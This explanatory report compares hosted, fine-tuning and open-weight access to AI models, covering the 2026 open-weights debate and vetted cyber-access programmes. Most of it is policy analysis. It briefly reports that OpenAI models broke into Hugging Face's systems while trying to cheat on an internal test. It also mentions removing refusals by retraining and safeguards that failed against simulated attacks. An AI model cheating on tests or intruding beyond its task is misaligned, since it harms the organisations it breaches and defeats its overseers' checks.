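# Safety Tradeoffs Between Hosted, Fine-Tuning and Open-Weight Access to AI Models

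## What hosted access, fine-tuning access and open weights mean

AI developers share their models in three main ways. With hosted access, the model stays on a company's servers and people send it requests over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests). With hosted fine-tuning, customers can also retrain the model on their own examples, but the retrained model stays on the company's servers. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model as files that anyone can download, change and run. The choice affects who can use or misuse a model and what the developer can still do after someone misuses it. Developers have argued about this choice since at least 2019, when the US company OpenAI held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

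### Weights, inference and fine-tuning

A language model is essentially a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the calculation predicts text well and gives useful answers. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which about 104 billion are active at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and anyone who obtains the weights has the result of that spending.

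Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to change how a model behaves. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so it needs enough computer memory to hold the whole model and all the corrections to it. Most people use a method that needs less memory. The best known, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A model's weights form large grids of numbers. For a grid W with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin grids, B (d by r) and A (r by k), where r is a small number such as 8, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Training so few numbers lets hobbyists adapt models that only a large company could have trained.

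Open-weight models are less open than open-source software, which comes with everything needed to inspect, rebuild and redistribute it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most publicly released models come without their training data or training code, so outsiders can modify them but cannot reproduce them. Many also carry licences that forbid certain uses, but a licence does little to prevent those uses once the files are out. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's terms prohibited it. The weights matter most for misuse, because a person who has them can run and retrain the model without the original training data or code.

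### Two layers of safeguards

Developers can build safeguards into a model's weights and add others on the server that runs it. Safeguards in the weights include refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Safeguards on the server include filters on requests and answers, logs, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and identity checks. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes how a developer who does not want a language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data, or could leave the model alone and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis.

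The outer layer can make a large difference. In 2026, the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. OODA Loop's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes them as sharing one base model, with restrictions on Fable that Mythos lacks in areas such as cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, safeguards in the current version flag many queries about biology and cybersecurity and pass them to a less capable model to answer.

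Somebody who downloads a model gets only the inner layer, which includes its trained refusals. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, the flagging and rerouting would stay on its servers, and the downloader would have something close to Mythos. The downloader could also retrain the weights, which can remove the refusals.

### The tiers of access

A clinic that wants an assistant to answer patients' health questions in Swahili cannot assume that a general chatbot will be good enough. Models are trained on much less Swahili than English, and Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data. The clinic will want to adapt and test the model, and how far it can do so depends on the access tier.

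**App.** Nurses at the clinic type questions into a chatbot. The clinic can improve its questions but change little else, because users of such an interface generally cannot go beyond what the provider has built (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). The provider can read the conversations, filter them, close the account, or quickly replace the model with a repaired one.

**API.** A programmer at the clinic writes software that sends patients' text messages to the model, along with standing instructions, some model answers in good Swahili and the relevant page of the national treatment guidelines. These additions don't change the weights, but they can considerably narrow what the assistant does. Shevlane describes a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 whose hidden prompt contained two mathematics questions with answers and one politics question with a polite refusal, in the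 hope that the model would stick to mathematics. The provider keeps all its controls. For instance, OpenAI caps customers on the lowest listed tier at 5,000 requests a minute, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* documentation. A clinic would never reach that cap, but it does limit large-scale abuse. The drawback for the clinic is that patients' messages go to an outside company. Anthropic by default retains data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring, and is preparing an alternative for businesses in which automated monitoring runs on records in the customer's own systems.

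With **vetted access**, the provider gives approved customers a stronger or less restricted model. Our clinic would rarely need one, but if it were studying an outbreak and the biology filter kept diverting its questions to a weaker model, it could apply to Anthropic's verification programme for life sciences research. It would have to show who it was and what it was doing, and Anthropic could still withdraw permission.

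**Hosted fine-tuning.** The clinic uploads a few thousand corrected Swahili conversations, the provider trains a model on them, and the clinic calls that model through the API. The provider can screen the examples and test the model before anyone uses it. The clinic never holds the weights, so it cannot move its model elsewhere, and the model lasts only as long as the base model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 mini and its fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. On 6 January, it will stop accepting new jobs from the last customers of its self-serve fine-tuning platform. A clinic that had tuned GPT-4.1 mini would lose its assistant and could not train a replacement on that platform.

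**Open weights.** The clinic downloads a model, trains an adapter on its own conversations and installs the result on a computer in the building. The assistant works when the internet is down, and patients' messages stay on site. Staff or outside researchers can study the model's internal computations as well as its answers. But nobody else monitors the model, so the clinic has to notice by itself if the assistant starts giving bad advice on doses.

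Hardware limits which models the clinic can run itself. Even stored compactly, at four bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory and need data-centre machines. The clinic would choose a much smaller model. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, were about 400 times larger than others. The clinic could also pay a cloud company to run a big open model, but messages would again leave the building, and the cloud company, instead of the developer, would decide what to log and filter. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release, meaning which parts of a system a developer makes available, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and whether the system does the job.

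| Tier | What the user can do | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| App | Prompt, through the provider's own interface. Cannot retrain, inspect or run offline | Logging, filtering, banning, patching, withdrawal |
| API | Prompt from the user's own software, with standing instructions. Cannot retrain, inspect or run offline | The same five controls, though an outside application may stand between the developer and the end user |
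| Vetted access | Prompt a stronger or less filtered model. Usually cannot retrain, inspect or run offline | The same five, with looser filtering and better knowledge of who the user is |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Prompt and retrain, within the provider's rules. Cannot inspect the weights or run offline | The same five, plus screening of training examples |
| Open weights | Prompt, retrain, inspect and run offline | None of the five over copies already downloaded. Can publish a patched version, which users may ignore |

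### Why a release cannot be undone

Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its apps and API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. If someone had found a serious flaw in those twelve days, the company could have fixed it or withheld the weights. After publication, it could not fix or recall copies that people had already downloaded. Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, which Bengio and colleagues think hinders casual misusers, but anyone who has kept a copy can post it again.

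A developer who is unsure about a model therefore has a reason to host it first, because it can release the weights later but can't recall them once they are out. Shevlane adds that a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change after release, for example when somebody builds a complementary tool that makes an old model more dangerous. A developer that hosts its model can respond to such changes.

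Waiting also has disadvantages for users such as the clinic. A company that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a useful one, whereas no company can switch off the model on the clinic's own computer. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or legal compliance. Claude Fable 5 became unavailable to customers for a time before Anthropic restored it.

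Developers who want to delay releasing a model's weights must also keep the files secure. In 2022 Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though they warn that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

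### How release practice developed

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to slow a model's release with GPT-2, which it trained in four sizes. It published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, and wanted time to study each size before publishing the next. In the meantime, four universities and institutes examined the model under legal agreements or through a secure interface.

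Over those nine months, OpenAI's monitoring found people discussing misuse, but no significant action towards it. This is weak evidence of safety, since the monitoring covered public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that it could miss governments and skilled criminal groups. The delay was also becoming less effective, because students at Brown University had replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done.

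In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and let approved customers use the model through an API. Shevlane called this approach "structured access" and argued that it differed in kind from what OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Model weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. With structured access, a developer can let people use the tool for certain purposes without giving them the information. With GPT-2, OpenAI had only limited how much information it released, by holding back the larger models. This was a crude limit because the smaller models were worse at everything, harmful or not. Microsoft researchers had tried another partial restriction, publishing a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model without restriction, while the rest couldn't use it at all.

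In 2023, Solaiman placed the options on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman plotted releases from 2018 to 2022 on this scale and found that large companies moved towards the closed end after GPT-2. The table of sharing options in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven levels, including a separate one for API fine-tuning. It divides the open end by whether data and code come with the weights and whether the licence restricts use. Bengio and colleagues treat staged release as a way of moving between levels rather than as a level itself. Neither scheme has a separate level for vetted access, which Solaiman treats as a restriction that developers can add to a hosted model or a download.

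### Where the leading models sit in late 2026

Most of the strongest models are hosted. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are all available by app and API. Access to the riskiest capabilities is limited to vetted users. Security teams and life scientists can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released the rest of the model first to organisations in an early-access programme, and paying customers were due to get it within days.

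Hosted fine-tuning has fallen behind the newest models. OpenAI does not support it for GPT-6 Astra, and since 7 May 2026 its self-serve fine-tuning platform has been closed to organisations that had not used it before. At the time, a developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* counted only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini, all from 2025, as available for fine-tuning. A new customer who wants to retrain a model near the frontier now has to look mainly to open weights.

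The best open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 53 for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called these figures a first for an open-weight model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. The research group Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability, averaged over the models released since January 2026. The lag in any one dangerous skill may be longer or shorter, but if the average is a fair guide, a company that limits such a skill to vetted users has months, and probably not years, before a comparable model is free to download.

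## The case for releasing weights openly

The best-known recent statement of the case for open release is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter that 25 companies and organisations published on 24 July 2026 to dissuade the US government from restricting open-weight models. The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, spread power more widely, give customers control, help outsiders find flaws and give defenders the same tools as attackers.

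### The letter of July 2026

Eight days earlier, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its rivals. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the government might ban advanced Chinese models. Officials had considered several restrictions the year before, including an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues blocked those plans because they feared stifling innovation, but some of those colleagues had since left. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the new options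 included sanctions and a ban on US cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models.

The first signatories included the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, and by 3 August Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 signatories. Only two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the letter's points about access, competition and customer control but disputed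 those about safeguards and defenders.

The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in computing power, datasets and testing tools for startups and researchers. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's outputs) as a normal technique, but accepted targeted rules against unlawful copying. Distillation was under debate because a White House official had just accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

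The Trump administration's voluntary framework for testing new models, finished in August, left released open models unrestricted, though Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) described the administration's policy on Chinese models as far from resolved. In November, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), officials were considering a milder measure that would require US companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

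### Wider access and lower cost

A startup or university that downloads a model avoids the cost of training one. The signatories add that such organisations can run a small, specialised model for routine work and pay a leading developer's prices only for hard problems. Users in lower-income countries may gain most, if they can get the hardware.

Open models are cheap to use partly because many companies can sell access to the same one, and competition between them pushes its price towards the cost of running it. A closed model's price is set by its developer. Frank Nagle of MIT and Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech compared prices from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models. Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word-sized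 pieces of text) and open ones 23 cents. Open models averaged about 90% of closed models' performance and usually caught up with a new closed model within 13 weeks, but closed models still handled almost 80% of the tokens. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching wherever an open model served them better.

The estimate is probably too high. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, and the calculation leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle concedes can be significant. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. But many OpenRouter users have since switched to open-weight models, which produced 69.1% of the tokens in a later snapshot that Tunguz describes in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. The wider market has probably moved less, since OpenRouter users are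 unusually willing to change models.

### Competition and concentrated power

The provider of a hosted model decides who may use it, at what price and for what purposes. If a few companies provide all the best models, they make those decisions for much of the economy. James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, adds in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that these companies also decide whose values go into a tool that increasingly shapes how people work and think. Open weights weaken this control because a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move the same model to another host, and a competitor can build on the model.

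Events in 2026 strengthened the argument that a small group, whether executives or officials, can give some companies better tools than their rivals have. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which organisations could use their strongest cybersecurity models. In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had started to determine which organisations could use the newest models, although an official denied that it approves releases.

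The signatories also warn that a few closed models create "single points of failure", because a breach or fault at one provider can affect all its customers at once. This part of the argument is weaker, since a flaw in a popular open model would also affect everyone who runs it, and nobody could patch all the copies.

Open weights do more to spread power over the use of AI than power over its development, because few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Landay warns that if "open" just means downloadable, the result will be the "same concentration of power, different flag". Nathan Lambert, whose newsletter Interconnects signed the letter, expects open models to create more value overall, but he also expects the leading labs to become an oligopoly resembling today's cloud market. Such an oligopoly would still have less power over its customers if they could switch to an open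 model that was only a few months behind the leading ones.

### Customers' control and continuity

A business that builds on a hosted model can lose access to it without warning. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic after a dispute about how serious a security vulnerability was. The controls took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Landay fears that governments could use access to closed models as leverage in trade disputes.

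A company that runs an open model on its own machines avoids such interruptions, keeps its data and owns any improvements it makes by fine-tuning. Landay argues that customers of hosted models become more dependent over time, because the provider accumulates their history and they lose more by leaving.

Downloading a model's weights protects a business from its provider's decisions, but a government can still ban the model. A US ban on Chinese models could have forced Airbnb to replace Qwen, the Alibaba model behind its customer-service agent, wherever the model ran.

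### Outside scrutiny and safety research

Supporters of open weights think that outsiders will find more flaws in a model if they can examine it directly. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report the conclusions of a project involving more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. They argue that openness also lets the people who deploy a model build safeguards for their own languages and settings, instead of relying on one company's idea of safety. They admit that the tools for this are immature, with few multilingual safety tests and limited defences for AI agents.

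The best evidence on how researchers use open weights comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a 2025 study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight open model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3. They found 258 that needed the weights and sorted these by what the researchers had done. For comparison, they also looked at 137 papers that used closed models.

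| Kind of study | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send requests and study the answers | Not counted | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model for a task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examination | Study its internal calculations | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compression | Shrink it to run on less hardware | 27% | No |
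| Modification | Change its workings, for example to handle longer documents | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Widen its general knowledge with large amounts of new text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge it with other models, or connect it to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular machines | 1% | No |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Researchers who used closed models almost always only prompted them. Miller and colleagues had to search specifically for papers that fine-tuned a closed model through an API, and found eight.

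OpenAI's fine-tuning API limited what researchers could do, even though it was the most flexible one the CSET researchers knew of. In June 2025, it accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data unless a customer asked for more, and it offered three training methods with a handful of settings. Researchers could see a few measures of how well training was going, but not what had changed inside the model. During the CSET study, OpenAI halved the data limit. When a company retires a model, other researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it.

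Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers in Singapore identified layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical to safe behaviour, then edited them to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), which they could not have done by prompting. Other safety questions can be studied without weights. In one study, researchers used only prompts to test how easily 15 models that handle images, some of them closed, misread altered pictures.

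The study shows that researchers use weights in many ways, but it can't show what share of AI research depends on them, because Miller and colleagues selected papers that relied on weights. They also didn't measure whether the research made AI safer. Most of the models they covered had between 7 and 70 billion weights, small enough to run on one or a few graphics chips. This supports keeping a good supply of open models for researchers, but gives less reason to publish the most powerful ones, which few university labs could run. Companies could also offer researchers deeper access through an API, although Miller and colleagues think fear of exposing trade secrets discourages companies from doing so.

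Critics object to the signatories' comparison of open weights to open-source software, arguing that weights released without training data allow much less scrutiny. Landay calls such releases "open distribution" because users can run the model but can't see how the developer built it. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) checked 40 models that were not fully closed and found that none qualified as open-source AI.

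The missing training data matters more for some questions than others. The non-profit developer Ai2 publishes the training data for its Olmo models as well as the weights. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes a study that used this data, and copies of the model saved during training, to show that paraphrased test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. Outsiders could hardly have shown this from the finished weights. But none of the eight model families in the CSET study had public training data, and researchers still managed all the kinds of work in the table. Weights alone are a poor substitute for open source, but they let outsiders test far more than an API does.

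### Equal tools for defenders

Computer security staff often need to study or reproduce an attack to stop it, so their requests can look like an attacker's. The signatories argue that these defenders need models as capable as those used against them.

Hugging Face, one of the signatories, had just had this problem after an AI agent broke into its systems in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to help them analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and the credentials in the log never left the company.

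OpenAI later confirmed that its own models had carried out the attack while trying to cheat on an internal test, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. This also supports the signatories' warning that closed models can fail dangerously. But the incident doesn't settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers, since attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Vetted access could help defenders, but a team that had not applied before an attack might have to wait.

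### Modified copies and lost control

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The developer loses control of the weights, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, so somebody could remove a model's refusals and pass on the copy without the developer knowing. But they argue that defenders need comparable models and that closed models have dangers of their own.

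Other supporters argue that restrictions would not work. Duane O'Brien, who heads the Open Source Initiative, writes in *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) that if American access were restricted, the rest of the world would keep using open models and Americans would be less able to study and secure them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that nobody can recall a downloaded model, but expects more dangerous Chinese models to spread if the United States withdraws from open-weight development.

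These are good reasons not to ban models that are already public. They apply less to an unreleased model that can do something dangerous that no public model can. Its developer can keep that ability from most people by withholding the weights, at least until someone else publishes a similar model.

### The signatories' commercial interests

Many signatories would make money from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Forlini notes that it may need new customers as OpenAI and Anthropic try to depend on it less. Replit builds its products on other companies' models and wants those models to be cheaper. OpenAI sells closed models, but Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. The closed developers' warnings may be self-interested too, since restrictions on open models would remove cheap competitors. In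 *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, sees self-interest on all sides, including among academics, for whom open models are "a lifeline".

These interests don't refute the letter, since a company can profit from a true claim. But they make independent evidence more important, because the signatories cite no studies. The CSET study provides some evidence for the research argument. The letter contains no comparable evidence that openness makes AI safer overall.

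The companies' motives also affect how long the supply of open models will last. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to developers, and conclude that longer-term considerations play a central role. Volunteers can maintain an open-source program with their own labour, but as Artzi points out, training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and electricity, which somebody has to pay for. A company that changes strategy may stop publishing weights. Its users would keep the models they had already downloaded, but would have to look elsewhere for better ones.

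## The case for keeping the most dangerous models hosted

Supporters of hosting accept much of what the open letter's signatories say about ordinary models. They object to publishing the weights of a model that could give many people serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A developer that keeps such a model on its own servers can still act when somebody misuses it. Anthropic and OpenAI host their strongest cybersecurity models and loosen the safeguards only for approved users.

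### What a developer can do from the server

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls that a developer has over a model it hosts but loses over every downloaded copy. The main ones all depend on requests passing through the developer's machines.

- **Monitoring.** Users have to send their requests to the server to get an answer, so the developer can check them. A downloaded copy sends nothing back. Stored records can also expose an attack that somebody has split into many harmless-looking requests, which is one reason Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its strongest models.
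- **Rate limits.** The server counts each account's requests and can refuse more. Only hardware limits a person who has the weights.
- **Bans.** The developer can stop answering an account, and identity checks make it harder for the same person to open another. A downloaded copy needs no account.
- **Patches.** Everyone uses the developer's copy, so a repair reaches all users at once. The developer can also relax a safeguard that proves too strict, as Anthropic did when it changed Fable 5's biology filters to flag far fewer harmless questions.
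- **Withdrawal.** If the developer finds a danger it can't patch, it can switch the model off, because it controls every copy.

How much these controls achieve depends on how well the provider notices misuse.

Hosting also keeps safety tests relevant for longer. A test before release covers one version of a model. Once the weights are public, other people retrain the model, merge it with others, connect it to software that acts without supervision and post the results online. Toh and Jain point out that some of these versions would have failed the original test, and nobody has to test them before use. A host can test each change before customers get it. This hardly matters for a weak model, because even the worst modified version can't do much harm. Toh and Jain would therefore leave weak models open and add controls as capability rises.

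### Amodei's position and the MAIAM proposal

Dario Amodei set out Anthropic's position a few days after the open letter came out, when critics were accusing the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. In the statement, which Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Banning US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, Amodei argued, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Amodei supports three other measures:

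- **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models and use them for military dominance or repression. It could do so without publishing any weights.
- **Action on distillation.** Governments should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers come within a few months of the best US models with fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
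- **Mandatory testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo tests before release for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment problems (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). Amodei welcomes proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

Only mandatory testing directly concerns how developers share their models. Amodei thinks open models may be more dangerous than closed ones, but wants tests to establish whether they are. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to some because it has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

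Amodei uses biology as an example of how broad access could help attackers more than defenders. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus. Defending against it would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the development and rollout of COVID-19 vaccines. Amodei presents this as a concern for testers to investigate, not as an established fact.

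Toh and Jain go further and would never let the public download models in the top tier. They propose three tiers, named for learning, exploration and frontier work. Open weights suit the learning tier, and some models in the exploration tier could be open too. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through a controlled interface. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would rate each model from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes in the field it serves (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The highest rating decides the tier:

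T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A modest tutoring program could therefore be placed in the top tier if it could run unsupervised for long periods and acquire its own computing power.

Amodei and MAIAM would treat some models differently. Suppose a developer trained a model that had dangerous hacking skills, and nobody could remove its refusals. Testers might clear it for open release under Amodei's approach, but its skills alone would put it in MAIAM's top tier. Under MAIAM, a good safety record can only widen access within a tier.

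Toh and Jain leave the hardest decisions to regulators. Under their proposal, permitted access must shrink as capability grows, but the curves in the paper are only illustrative, so regulators would have to choose the thresholds. It also matters whether the top tier covers models near the frontier or models above a fixed level of danger, because a model that leads today will be ordinary in a year or two but no less dangerous. Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish regardless, so they claim only that MAIAM would make open releases of frontier models rarer.

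### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, the best-known vetted-access programme, on 7 April 2026. The company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and the company decided not to sell it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to search for flaws in important software, with up to $100 million of free usage. The partners included Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation, which all signed the letter in favour of open weights three months later. Early on, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

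Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people.

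A week later, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers divert some requests from Fable to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It made the biology filter especially broad after finding that Mythos-class models, without being trained for the task, outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists need this skill, but it might also help someone design a dangerous virus.

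Because the classifiers run separately from the model, Anthropic can remove them for only some users. It gave cyber defenders a version without the cyber classifier, and planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology classifier but with the cyber classifier still on. It could not offer these combinations securely if users held the weights.

In August, the company started offering some results from Mythos without access to the model. A customer of its Claude Security service can submit code and get back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that most of the risk comes from people who can steer the model directly.

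In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme for other security teams and created three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

| Level | Who can apply | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Operators of critical infrastructure of any size, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, and individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Respond to attacks, analyse malware and check flaws |
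| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Also carry out authorised test attacks, but not deploy ransomware or damage physical systems |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and bank transfers, reviewed together with the US government | Test those systems, with the fewest blocks |

Anthropic tested two of these levels on simulated multi-stage attacks. The public model's safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempts. The Red Team Access safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Red Team customers therefore have something close to an unguarded model for this kind of work, and Anthropic relies on having chosen them well and on noticing if they misuse it.

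OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, put more weight on verifying individuals, and by April 2026 it was expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says the company wanted to rely on identity checks and clear criteria because it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Users in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI now offers such access under the name Daybreak, and its *Request Daybreak Access* page says that vetting won't prevent all misuse.

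OpenAI has still had to choose who gets its strongest tools. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company initially limited GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November, to a small number of approved customers.

### A head start for defenders

Neither company expects to keep these abilities to itself for long. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It wants defenders to use that time to fix their software.

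The argument depends on attackers having less work to do than defenders. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that can find a flaw in hospital software. An attacker who finds the flaw can exploit it straight away. The software's maker has to confirm it, write a patch, test it, send it out and wait for hospitals to install it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and installing the patches takes longer. If the maker gets the model first, it can do this work before attackers have a similar tool, and the patch will still protect hospitals once attackers have one.

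The head start therefore helps only if defenders fix flaws, and the public evidence on this is disappointing. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Todd notes that this figure comes from a survey of some partners, fewer than half of whom disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

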